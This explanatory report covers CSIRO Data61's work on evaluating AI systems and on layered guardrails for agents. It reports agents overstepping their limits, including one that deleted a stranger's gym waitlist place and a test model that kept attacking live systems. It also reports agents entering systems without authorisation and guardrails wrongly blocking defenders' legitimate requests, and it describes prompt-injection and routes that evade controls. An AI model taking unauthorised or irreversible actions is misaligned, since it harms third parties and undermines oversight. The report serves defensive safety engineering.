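# CSIRO Data61's Work on AI System Evaluation and Safety Engineering

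## Data61 and the case for treating AI safety as systems engineering

CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, is Australia's national science agency. For about ten years, a unit called Data61 housed its research on data, software and robotics. A group of software engineers in that unit has worked for much of the 2020s on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The group treats safety as a matter of systems engineering, the discipline of making many parts work together reliably. It starts from the whole product, whereas much AI safety research starts from whether the model, the trained program at the product's core, behaves well. Besides the model, the product includes an interface, tools, data stores, and checks on inputs and outputs.

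### The unit and its people

Data61 grew out of the Australian government's decision to stop funding National ICT Australia (NICTA), a computing research centre that dated from 2002. The government announced the decision in May 2014. CSIRO entered talks to take over the centre, and in August 2015 the two bodies confirmed a merger under the name Data61, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with Manufacturing amalgamation* (2026).

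In May, CSIRO (2026) announced that it would combine Data61 with its Manufacturing unit as "CSIRO Technology" and phase out the Data61 brand. On its website, CSIRO now calls the merged body the Technology Research Unit. It belongs to a larger portfolio named in a July job notice, CSIRO's *Executive Director Technology, National Facilities and Collections* (2026). The merger followed two years of staff losses. The CSIRO Staff Association, the staff union, counts some 120 departures from Data61 since July 2024, about half of them resignations, with early-career researchers the largest group. A CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm that figure to the news site InnovationAus, though the union says CSIRO had conceded it the previous November.

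Three people matter most to Data61's work on AI safety. Liming Zhu came to Data61 from NICTA, directed its software research from 2015 and headed the whole unit from 2025 until the merger, according to CSIRO's profile *Dr Liming Zhu*. Zhu is also a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and gave a 2023 keynote titled "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI", which is a fair summary of the programme. Qinghua Lu leads the Software Systems research group, according to CSIRO's profile *Dr Qinghua Lu*. Boming Xia was first author of the group's two main papers on evaluation, written while he was at Data61 and UNSW. He has since moved to Adelaide, where he holds a research fellowship at the Responsible AI Research Centre, according to Adelaide University's *Mr Boming Xia*. Zhenchang Xing, a regular co-author, links the group to the Australian National University.

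CSIRO and the University of Adelaide launched the Adelaide centre with the South Australian government in December 2024, according to CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* (2024). CSIRO contributes expertise in software engineering, and the university in machine learning. Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* lists Lu and Dino Sejdinovic under the centre's theme on evaluating AI systems.

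### A model is one part of a system

A model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "bicycle". An AI system is what people use, and it contains one or more models along with a good deal of ordinary software. *Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car that parks itself. The car needs a model that recognises objects, which engineers can test on its own. But the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles, which the recognition test doesn't measure. Even if the model passes, the steering software might turn too late to avoid a bollard that the model identified correctly.

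The example is a one-sentence illustration in the paper, with no experiment behind it. The point hardly needs one, since a good component does not guarantee a good system. But the example doesn't show how often harm in practice comes from the model and how often from everything else. A developer with a limited testing budget would want to know that, and the answer probably differs a great deal between a parking system and a chatbot.

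Conversely, a flawed model may be acceptable if other parts of the system catch its errors or limit the damage. Suppose a car's recognition model misses one obstacle in a thousand, but the car also has a distance sensor that stops it whenever something comes too close. If the sensor catches nine of every ten obstacles the model misses, the car hits one in ten thousand. But if the sensor and the model tend to miss the same things, such as thin poles, the gain shrinks towards nothing, and only testing the two together will show this.

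A model's surroundings can also make it more dangerous. Xia and colleagues use the term "environmental affordances" for factors such as access to tools, safety checks and the way users interact with the system, which affect what it can do. A mistake that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chat window can move money if the model is connected to a company's payment account. The company that trained the model cannot foresee every such connection, so it cannot test whether each later use is safe. Xia and colleagues criticise AI producers' internal evaluations because they tend to exclude the other organisations in the AI supply chain, meaning the firms that supply, integrate, deploy and use a system after the model leaves its maker. They think those organisations also need to carry out evaluations.

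The model still matters, and the group's 2024 taxonomy of evaluations gives testing models alone a large role. However, Xia and colleagues stress protections outside the model over those trained into it, and they give no measurements that compare the two. A sceptic could reply that trained-in protections matter more as models become more capable. A distance sensor works because a parking model does not try to get around it, but if a model can get past its external checks, safety depends much more on how the model itself behaves.

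### Foundation models, agents and guardrails

The foundation models now in use have strengthened the case for looking at whole systems. These are large models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), which work with text, are the best-known kind. Because one model may be used in a tutoring app, a hospital and a bank, evaluators learn less about any one of these uses by testing the model alone than they learn about the car by testing the parking model.

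An agent is a system that uses a foundation model to plan and carry out steps towards a goal, often by operating other software. In *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) call agents "compound AI systems" because they may contain a planning module, a memory, a context manager and safety checks as well as a language model. They warn that tests which score only a model's answers can miss flawed reasoning, misuse of a tool or an unintended side effect. For example, an agent that books travel might answer every test question about flights correctly and then book the wrong date because its memory kept a detail from an earlier trip.

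A guardrail is a mechanism that keeps a system's behaviour within set limits. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes guardrails that filter unsuitable material from a foundation model's inputs and check its responses. Some guardrails are simple rules, while others are models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies risky content in prompts and responses. Model-based guardrails make mistakes of their own, so they also need testing.

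Software engineers distinguish what a system does from how well it does it, and call properties of the second kind quality attributes. A translation service's function is to turn French into faithful English. Its quality attributes include how well it keeps clients' documents private, stays up under heavy use and resists attack. When engineers treat safety as a quality attribute, they can write requirements for it before anyone builds the product and debate the trade-offs openly. For example, a stricter filter may slow the service down and block some harmless requests.

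### Safety by design

Designing for safety means building protection into a system's architecture (its parts and how they connect) from the start. CSIRO (2025) calls much the same idea "responsible by design", which it describes as building safety, security, privacy and reliability into a system from start to finish. Ming Ding, a group leader at CSIRO, says this matters because without proper safeguards, the risk falls on a system's users, who can do little to prevent or repair a failure.

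The designer of an assistant that handles a company's email can plan for misuse early by letting the assistant draft messages but not send them, passing every outgoing message through a single check, and keeping a log that a person can inspect. A team that tries to add the same protections a year later has to find every route by which the assistant already reaches the outside world. The early decisions take little work, but they require the designer to guess which failures will matter, which is hard with a general-purpose model.

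Much of the Data61 group's work is meant to help with those decisions. It often takes the form of a reference architecture, a reusable template that lays out which parts a kind of system should have and how they connect. To create these templates, the group draws on literature reviews, which search published work under a fixed protocol so that another team could in principle repeat the search. A systematic review covers research papers, and a multivocal review also covers practitioner material such as company blogs and software tools. These reviews are useful for collecting what other people have tried and recommended, but they cannot show that a system built from the template is safer than one built without it. That would require comparing actual systems.

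### The main papers

- May 2023: Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *QB4AIRA*, assemble a bank of 293 questions for assessing AI risk, drawn from five existing frameworks.
- April 2024: Xia and colleagues propose shared terms and a taxonomy for evaluating AI systems.
- May 2024: Liu and colleagues catalogue recurring design solutions for agents.
- 2024: Lu, Zhu and three co-authors set out a reference architecture for systems that use foundation models, which the magazine *IEEE Software* chose as its best paper of the year.
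- 2025: Shamsujjoha, Lu, Zhao and Zhu present a "Swiss cheese" design, with several layers of guardrails around an agent, at the International Conference on Software Architecture.
- November 2025: Xia and colleagues revise their 2024 paper on evaluating agents continuously, during development and after release.

The first two papers in the list cover AI systems in general, while most of the later ones are about agents, where the components around the model are most numerous and perform the most functions.

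### The group's public role

Zhu and Lu have both served on international expert bodies. Zhu was Australia's representative on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026). The report synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. Lu is the Australian among the 40 experts on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as listed in *Panel Members*, and according to CSIRO leads its working group on security, systems and environmental implications. These appointments are evidence of professional standing, but they do not show that either body has adopted the group's methods.

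CSIRO's main link to the Australian government on AI safety is the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and placed inside the industry department. The Institute's *About us* page names CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, as technical partners. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described a joint project on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. CSIRO leads the project, which examines how humans can oversee and verify capable systems at scale, and the Institute and British partners support it. Charlton expected results before the end of the year.

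Data61 researchers helped with government testing before the Institute existed. Data61 was one of five Australian groups that lent technical expertise to an international exercise testing whether AI models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise.

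CSIRO also developed the *Guidance for AI Adoption* with the National AI Centre, the government body that advises businesses on using AI. CSIRO describes the guidance as six essential practices for organisations new to AI. It also credits Zhu with contributions to Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. Its most specific claim of uptake is that the AI Assurance Framework of New South Wales adopted an adapted version of the question bank. This is CSIRO's account of its own influence, and a government's adoption of the questions does not prove that they catch risks.

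Australian policy is moving from voluntary guidance towards law. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent entered a health department website without authorisation in June. The regulator would hold companies that offer the most advanced models in Australia to legislated standards, including security controls at every stage of development and deployment, as ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government has not yet set penalties, and ABC News mentioned no role for CSIRO.

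## The 2024 taxonomy for evaluating AI systems

Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing argued for evaluating whole systems in a short paper, "Towards AI Safety: A Taxonomy for AI System Evaluation", which they posted in April 2024. They later published it as a peer-reviewed conference paper under the title "An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety". The paper contains a shared vocabulary, a taxonomy that sorts evaluations by what they examine, and a map that links evaluations to the stages of a system's development and the organisations involved.

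### A shared vocabulary

"An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety" argues that AI researchers, software engineers and governance specialists hinder one another by using the same words differently. To a machine learning researcher, for example, validating a model means scoring it, soon after its initial training, on a set of examples reserved for the purpose. Testing it means scoring it again on a separate set, to see how well it handles new material. To a software engineer, validation means confirming that a product suits the people who will use it. A machine learning team can therefore truthfully report that it has validated a model that no user has ever tried. A regulator concerned with harm to people and society might take the word to mean more than either profession intends.

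Xia and colleagues make "evaluation" the umbrella term. It covers any assessment against specific criteria, whether or not anyone runs the software. The narrower terms are easier to tell apart with one product in mind, such as a tool that listens to a doctor's consultation and writes up the notes:

- Testing means running the tool on chosen cases. Each test case specifies an input, a procedure and an expected result, so a tester might play a recorded consultation and compare the notes with a correct set.
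- Verification means checking the tool against its written requirements. If recordings must disappear after a day, an engineer can run the tool and look for old files, or simply read the code.
- Validation means confirming that the tool serves its intended use, for example that doctors can rely on the notes in a busy clinic.
- Benchmarking means comparing performance on reference tasks, for example by scoring the tool and its rivals on the same public set of recordings.
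- Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. A wrong dose might enter a patient's record.
- Impact assessment means looking at wider and longer-term effects on people and society. Patients might become less frank once they know that software is listening.

These categories overlap. Testing is one way to verify or validate a system, and a single test run can do both if the tester compares the result with the specification (verification) and with what doctors need (validation). The taxonomy also distinguishes accuracy, or how faithfully a model or system completes its task, from correctness, or whether the whole system works as specified. The doctor's tool could transcribe every word accurately but still fail on correctness by filing the notes under the wrong patient.

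The paper does not always follow its own definitions. It defines benchmarks as public datasets and metrics, but later names the European Union's AI Act as a benchmark for general AI systems. Checking a product against a law is closer to the paper's definition of verification. The paper also lists risk assessment under system evaluation but not model evaluation, then includes a "risk evaluation" for models. These inconsistencies matter more than they would in most papers because consistent terminology is one of the main things this one offers.

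### Evaluating the parts

The taxonomy has two levels. At the component level, evaluators examine a system's non-AI software, data, models and guardrails separately.

Non-AI software includes user interfaces and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The taxonomy recommends unit tests for these, which are short checks of a single piece of code that software teams have long used.

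Data counts as an AI component because it shapes what a model learns. Evaluators check that it is accurate, complete, consistent and up to date. They also use fairness metrics to look for bias, and examine how the organisation collects, stores, processes and shares it. Recordings used to train the doctor's tool might be accurate but include few speakers with strong accents, so the notes would be worst for those patients.

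The taxonomy then distinguishes narrow models, which do one or more specific tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of tasks, including some that their developers never intended. "General AI" here includes the large language models now in use and does not imply human-level intelligence. Evaluators assess a narrow model's accuracy and its quality attributes, such as robustness, security and fairness. They also consider risk, because a shortfall in one of these attributes, such as bias in a model that lacks fairness, can cause harm.

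A general model needs broader testing. Evaluators start with benchmarks, which give a baseline and a comparison with rival models, and then test the model on datasets chosen to include unusual cases. The list of risks is also longer and includes copyright infringement, which arises because developers train these models on so much material.

The taxonomy gives guardrails their own category, whether or not they contain AI, and lists four attributes to evaluate. A guardrail should generalise, staying effective across different models, systems and settings. It should be customisable. For example, when a driver's hands leave the wheel, a car might issue a warning in one region and slow down in another. It should be interpretable, so that users can understand it, an attribute that was added after the first version of the paper. Finally, it should align with safety, ethical and regulatory standards.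 Generality and customisation are in some tension, since a guardrail that an operator has tuned closely to one hospital may work badly in the next. The paper does not discuss how to balance the two.

### Evaluating the assembled system

At the system level, evaluators examine the assembled product in its surroundings. Some quality attributes only make sense here, such as how easy the product is to use and maintain and how well it works with other software. The methods depend on whether the AI is narrow or general, and the pattern is much the same for models and for systems:

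| What evaluators assess | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk | Evaluation against specifications and quality standards | Benchmarking against shared standards |
| Accuracy, and correctness for whole systems | Testing | Benchmarking and testing |
| Capability | Not included | Benchmarking and testing, including red teaming |

Capability evaluation covers everything a general model or system can do, including unplanned or dangerous abilities. It includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For a system, evaluators also examine how environmental affordances, such as access to tools, change what it can do compared with the model alone.

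The taxonomy includes no capability evaluation for narrow AI, even though a narrow model can have dangerous uses beyond its intended one. A model that designs medicines, for example, could be used to look for poisons. The rationale for the omission is that narrow AI has a specialised function in a defined domain, so there should be little to discover beyond how well it performs that function. Yet Xia and colleagues themselves count "highly capable Narrow AI" among the advanced systems that raise safety concerns. An evaluator following the taxonomy would have to catch a use like the poison search under quality and risk, where the examples given for narrow models are robustness, security and fairness.

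### Six roles in the supply chain

The map links evaluations to the stages of a system's development and to six roles. It is adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework.

For the doctor's tool, the AI producer is the company that developed the speech model. The provider sells the note-taking product, and a partner supplies a related service, such as integration, data or auditing. The hospital that makes the tool available to its staff is the deployer, and the doctor is the user. The patient is an affected entity, a category that also includes communities and other systems. One organisation can fill more than one role. For example, an organisation that uses a system is sometimes also its deployer.

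The argument for involving all these parties is that they can see different things. A hospital can notice that the notes contain errors when the ward is noisy, which the producer may never hear about. The producer can inspect the training data, which the hospital probably cannot. According to the paper, if only the producer evaluates the system, critical safety and performance problems may go unnoticed until they reach users.

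### A worked example: the gym booking

An incident in Australia shows the taxonomy's uses and limits. In August 2026, the ABC reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from a gym waitlist after its user, Andrew, asked it to book him into a popular class. He was running OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, on Anthropic's model Claude.

The gym's software showed human visitors its booking limits but did not enforce them, according to Zhu in CSIRO's *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026). The agent could therefore book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for another class. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the waitlist, which moved Andrew up to third, according to Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (2026).

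The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* attributes the deletion to a gap in the software, which rejected requests to make a booking or join a waitlist on another member's behalf but had no such check on cancellations. Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but the software blocked it from putting the other person back. That person would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue.

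Component-level evaluation of the gym's software would have caught both faults. A tester could have requested a class beyond the booking limit, or tried to cancel a stranger's place, and checked that the software refused each time. Neither test involves any AI, and a gym member with some programming skill could have exploited the same gaps. But in the taxonomy's terms, the gym's software was an environmental affordance (something Andrew's assistant could reach) rather than a component of the assistant, so Andrew could have tested every part of his own system and found nothing wrong.

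Evaluating Claude by itself might have shown that it could spot a missing permission check. That skill is hardly a fault in itself, since security testers want it too. The harm came from using it on a real person's booking, which required a live connection to the gym and the freedom to act without asking.

Evaluators would therefore have needed to test the assembled assistant. They could have built a copy of the gym's website with the same gap, asked the agent for a better place on the waitlist and watched what it did. Tests of agents have found similar behaviour. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs. But someone has to think of including the gap, and Zhu warns in the CSIRO article that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Such a test would more likely have revealed a general tendency to exploit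 loopholes than this particular cancellation.

These tests can themselves be dangerous. Zhu describes evaluations in which Anthropic told agents they were in a simulation when they had mistakenly been given access to real systems. One model detected signs that it might be on the open internet, inferred that its targets could still be part of the exercise, and continued attacking. Because system-level evaluation requires realistic tools, evaluators also need safeguards of their own.

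Accounts of the gym incident disagree about the order of events, which affects what evaluators should have looked for. Sharma and Zhu place the cancellation after Andrew asked to move up the waitlist. The Next Web reports that the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place while trying out what it could do. All three accounts draw on the ABC's report, so the two-to-one split is weak evidence for either order. If the request came first, a tester should give agents goals they cannot legitimately achieve and see whether they stop. The security researcher Florian Roth stresses this reading, since the gym offered no proper way to jump the queue. If the cancellation came first, the test should be open-ended, because the user had not asked for anything like it.

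Risk assessment might have been more useful than either test, because it does not depend on guessing the flaw. An assessor could have listed the assistant's possible actions and marked those it might be unable to reverse. Cancelling a booking for a full class would be marked even if the gym's software were flawless, since the user could lose their own place. The assessor could then have required the assistant to ask before any cancellation.

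The six roles fit the case less well. Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers were producers. Andrew was the user, but he also put the system together, a job the taxonomy assigns to a partner. He was therefore the person best placed to evaluate the combination, but few private individuals would red-team a system before using it to book a gym class. The stranger was an affected entity, and nobody appears to have told them about it.

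The company behind the booking software was at most an affected entity, although it was the party that could have fixed the missing checks. The lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted in The Next Web, included the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system among those who might be legally liable. Of these, only the operator has no place in the AI supply chain. Leaving out such operators will matter more as agents use more of the web, because every website an agent can reach becomes part of its surroundings.

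### What the authors left out

The gym incident happened at the interface between a language model and an ordinary API. Xia and colleagues call the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but place it outside the paper's scope, so they give no method for evaluating it. This is an odd omission for software engineers, who usually test whether parts work together before they test the finished product. It also fits poorly with their description of system-level evaluation, which is supposed to cover how components interact.

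The taxonomy also leaves out how well guardrails work and focuses on their "inherent characteristics". For Andrew's assistant, effectiveness was the main issue. Graham Barlow, a writer at TechRadar, now tells agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The start-up Arcade sells a separate layer that checks each request against what the user is allowed to do. Either safeguard could score well on all four of the taxonomy's attributes and still let the cancellation through. Generalisability cannot be measured without some test of effectiveness, since it means staying effective in different settings.

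Guardrails can also fail by blocking legitimate requests. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack. According to Zhu's CSIRO article, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Customisability partly addresses this by letting an operator loosen the rules for a trusted security team, but evaluators would still need to count wrongful refusals as well as missed dangers.

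Despite its title, the paper does not contain a complete framework. It leaves the integrated version, which would combine model and system evaluation with general and context-specific criteria, to later work. The group's subsequent research on agents addresses process. The paper also reports no experiment, so there is no evidence that using the taxonomy helps teams find more faults.

This is a short conceptual paper, so rigorous empirical validation isn't expected. Its central distinction also proved useful in the gym case, where it separated a defect in the booking software from a defect in the agent's conduct. But the classification could be tested with little effort. Two teams could independently sort the same fifty published evaluations and see how often they agree, or apply the categories to past incidents and count the failures that fit no category. The gym case suggests that the supply-chain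 roles would need revision first.

Wide use would be another sign of the taxonomy's value, since a shared vocabulary helps only if people adopt it, but there is little sign of this in the academic literature. The Australian National University's entry for the paper shows five citations in Scopus, a database of published research. Five is few for a paper meant to give three professions a common language, though the count would miss most use inside companies and government agencies, where practical terminology is more likely to be adopted.

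## Layered guardrails for AI agents

The 2024 taxonomy lists four qualities of a good guardrail but does not cover where in a system to put one. The Data61 group addressed that question for agents later that year in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They argue that most existing guardrails protect a single point, usually the user's prompt or the model's output. An agent does a lot between those two points, and if a harmful step gets past the one guardrail, there is no other to stop it. They therefore propose guardrails at many points. The name comes from a risk management analogy in which every slice of Swiss cheese has holes, but a stack of slices leaves no way through as long as the holes are in different places.

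### The review behind the design

The design is based on a systematic literature review. The team searched in March 2024, scored each study from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including relevance to agents and practical use, and kept 32. The review could show that layered designs were missing from the literature, but it contained little evidence on whether they work.

The review lists 14 quality attributes. Seven describe what guardrails should protect in an agent: accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance with the law. The rest describe the guardrails themselves, which should be generalisable, customisable, adaptable, traceable, portable, interoperable and interpretable. Some of these are similar. For example, an operator changes a customisable guardrail by hand, while an adaptable one might learn to block a new insult on its own.

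The team also sorted the design options into six groups:

- the action a guardrail takes, with 13 possibilities
- its target, meaning the part of the agent's work that it checks
- how strict and how uniform its rules are
- whose requirements it enforces, from industry regulations down to one user's preferences
- the kinds of data it handles, such as text or images
- the technique behind it, which can be written rules, a trained model or both

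### One order through an agent

In the invented example below, a researcher asks a university laboratory's AI purchasing agent to buy a replacement freezer pump before Friday. In the Data61 architecture, the agent gathers context, makes a plan, calls tools to carry it out and stores memories along the way. Each pairing of a guardrail target with an action in the example comes from the options that Shamsujjoha and colleagues list.

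| Where the guardrail sits | What might go wrong | What the guardrail could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The researcher pastes in a credit card number | Filter out the number |
| Goal | The agent takes "before Friday" to mean "at any price" | Modify the goal to include the budget |
| Context | A supplier's web page contains hidden instructions for agents | Filter them out |
| Plan | The agent splits the order in two to stay under the approval limit | Validate the plan against the purchasing rules, then fall back to the previous step |
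| Tool call | The order is for an expensive pump from an unfamiliar supplier | Ask a human before sending it |
| Intermediate result | The supplier confirms ten pumps instead of one | Flag the mismatch |
| Memory | The agent is about to store a supplier's claim to be the laboratory's preferred vendor | Block the entry |
| Final result | The agent reports that the pump has arrived when it is only on order | Modify the message |

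The tool call matters most because it is the last chance to prevent harm outside the agent. Rejecting a bad plan takes a few seconds. Once the order has gone out, falling back restores the agent's earlier state but not the supplier's.

The team describes its pairings as illustrative and partly inferred, and some of the omissions are odd. The list includes flagging an intermediate result and passing it to a human, but not blocking it. It also omits validating a tool call, although later experiments most often tested checks on the details of a call before it runs.

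### Rules, trained models and records

Hard guardrails are fixed because they protect critical legal, ethical or safety standards, while soft guardrails can be adjusted to suit the circumstances. For example, the laboratory might never let the agent order from a supplier under sanctions, but might let it overspend on delivery when a freezer full of samples is warming up.

Designers separately choose how a guardrail reaches its decisions. A rule-based guardrail, such as a list of approved suppliers, is predictable but may miss cases its designers did not foresee. A learned guardrail (a trained model) can respond to such cases but needs more data and computing power. Hybrid guardrails combine the two but are more complex to build.

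The two choices affect each other in a way the paper does not discuss. If a trained model decides whether an order contains a banned chemical, the ban is only as reliable as the model's judgement, even if the policy is written as a hard rule.

The architecture also includes AgentOps, the infrastructure that records what an agent does at runtime. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) reviews 17 monitoring tools and sets out what this record should contain. The record breaks each run into nested steps, such as a search or a call to the model, so that an engineer can trace a wrong result to its source. All 15 tools in the paper's feature comparison could trace steps, but only six offered guardrails. The record can also show when a guardrail acted, what it did and what the result was. Auditors could use this information in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its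 purpose.

In the Swiss cheese design, AgentOps logs the agent's steps and the guardrails that acted on them, along with the time and the model version, and the system can use these records to switch on further guardrails. For instance, after the purchasing agent has twice tried to split an order, the system could require human approval for the rest of the day. Shamsujjoha and colleagues do not specify what should trigger each guardrail, and deciding this would be most of the work in practice.

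### Testing the cheese picture with numbers

The paper assumes that the layers have holes in different places, so one layer often covers those in another. It gives no failure rates, but invented ones can show how much depends on that assumption.

Suppose three guardrails each miss 10% of harmful actions, and any one of them can stop an action. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful actions get past all three. But suppose instead that 5% of harmful actions get past all three for a shared reason, such as a new kind of fraud that the language model behind all three guardrails fails to detect. The total is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high, and adding a fourth guardrail with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

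False alarms also accumulate. If each of the three guardrails wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests, again independently, together they stop about 5.9% of them (1 − 0.98³). When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests they stop will be harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests will include 100 harmful ones, and the guardrails will stop nearly all of those along with about 5,900 harmless ones. A person who has to review about 6,000 stopped requests to find 100 harmful ones may start approving them unread.

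Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that several guardrail layers can fail at once if they rely on the same language model. Using a different model in each layer helps only partly, because leading models are trained on much of the same data and every layer checks the same plan.

Bensalem and colleagues call the Swiss cheese paper by Shamsujjoha and colleagues the closest forerunner of their own design, but they disagree with how it divides the layers. The paper divides them by what each one guards, such as a prompt or a plan, while Bensalem and colleagues would divide them by when the necessary information becomes available. A guardrail can compare a plan with the user's instructions before the agent acts, but it can judge whether current conditions allow the plan only after the agent has observed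 them. For example, a check on Monday's plan could confirm that a laboratory's rules permit an order, but not that the budget remaining on Wednesday will cover it.

In their design, each layer checks something that the others can't, so all three have to work. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 72.9% of the time. The same reasoning applies to parts of the Data61 architecture, such as a privacy filter on prompts and a supplier check on orders, which don't back each other up because they look for different harms. The 0.1% figure applies only where several layers could each catch the same harm, and Shamsujjoha and colleagues do not work out where that is the case.

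Layered guardrails can also all miss the same action because none of them is placed where it could detect it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) identified 15 routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect and worked out which of them common arrangements of controls would check. Five routes escape every arrangement that stays outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so combining those arrangements still leaves the five unchecked. Controls in the kernel can cover nearly all the routes, but they detect only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, and not the request that led to them. Toyoda and colleagues tested four of the routes and based their conclusions about the rest on analysis of the designs.

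### What outside tests have measured

Shamsujjoha and colleagues left operational validation out of their paper's scope, so they did not compare agents with and without the layers. They planned to build guardrail services for a scientific agent platform, but the group does not appear to have published an implementation since. Two 2026 studies by other teams offer some evidence, but both focus on tool calls and neither tests a full stack of layers.

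Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, ran six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In nearly a third of the scenarios, they altered what the tools returned, for example by leaving out data or adding instructions meant to mislead the agent. They then placed three checks before each tool call. One looked for missing or invalid details, one for a necessary tool the agent had skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. When a call failed a check, the agent received feedback and could try again. After two failed retries, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

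With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of 429 runs that had previously succeeded. Across the six models, they raised overall scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. They raised every model's score more than safety instructions in the prompt did, and those instructions slightly lowered one model's score.

About four-fifths of the failures remained, but the checks may have caught some of them. If a check stopped a bad call and the agent still did not complete the task, the benchmark would have counted a failure. Many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a required step, so the results reflect reliability as much as safety.

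The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the scenarios, run the guardrails and judge the results, so the guardrails and the judge could miss the same errors. This is less of a concern because human reviewers vetted the scenarios and agreed with the judge on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the authors work for Vectara, whose agent platform was one of the three in the benchmark.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University studied "symbolic" guardrails, which enforce rules through ordinary program code instead of language models. For example, an airline's software can refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed, even if the agent requests it.

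The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify. They then examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of these (74%), 88 of them with only simple checks. The medical requirements are weaker evidence because language models wrote them.

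Finally, the team ran the agents with and without guardrails. Without them, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, even though their prompts contained the rules. The highest figure came from tasks designed to manipulate the agent. With guardrails, the figure was zero, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them.

Task success rose in every comparison, including from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant, although several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. This result is more informative because strict rules could easily have made the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why its action failed can look for a permitted alternative.

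Better models also broke rules less often. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. Both are now old, and newer models would probably do better. But a lower average rate of violations does not rule out specific actions, which is what a hospital worried about leaking its patient database needs.

Code could not enforce the remaining quarter of the requirements. Some concerned tone or forbade the agent to invent facts. Others required common-sense judgments, such as whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues would use learned guardrails for the critical requirements in this group and code wherever feasible. The approach works best for agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to write complete rules for a general-purpose assistant.

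### What runtime guardrails cannot repair

Designers decide what an agent can access before any runtime guardrails act on it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) argues that runtime filtering usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools and a poorly defined job. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that may order only from approved vendors. This rule works well at runtime because software can check the vendor before the order is sent. It is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. An agent that can also run programs and browse freely may find ways to spend money that bypass the vendor check.

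Other requirements are poorly suited to runtime rules, however narrow the agent is. Koch's example is ranking suppliers fairly. Fairness takes judgement, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

This position paper reports no experiment, but its argument fits the guardscope analysis because an agent with fewer tools has fewer routes to guard. The Swiss cheese paper includes access controls and limits on what tools can do, but no method for deciding which tools an agent should have.

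*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that controls on what an agent may do don't improve its judgement. The laboratory's agent could still buy an unreliable pump from an approved supplier, within budget, without breaking any rules.

### Independent checks and who controls them

Zhu again argued for layered guardrails in an August 2026 article for CSIRO, prompted partly by that summer's incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Zhu argues that alignment cannot depend on making one AI perfectly trustworthy, and calls for several independent checks. More rules would help only up to a point, because an agent still has to understand when each one applies.

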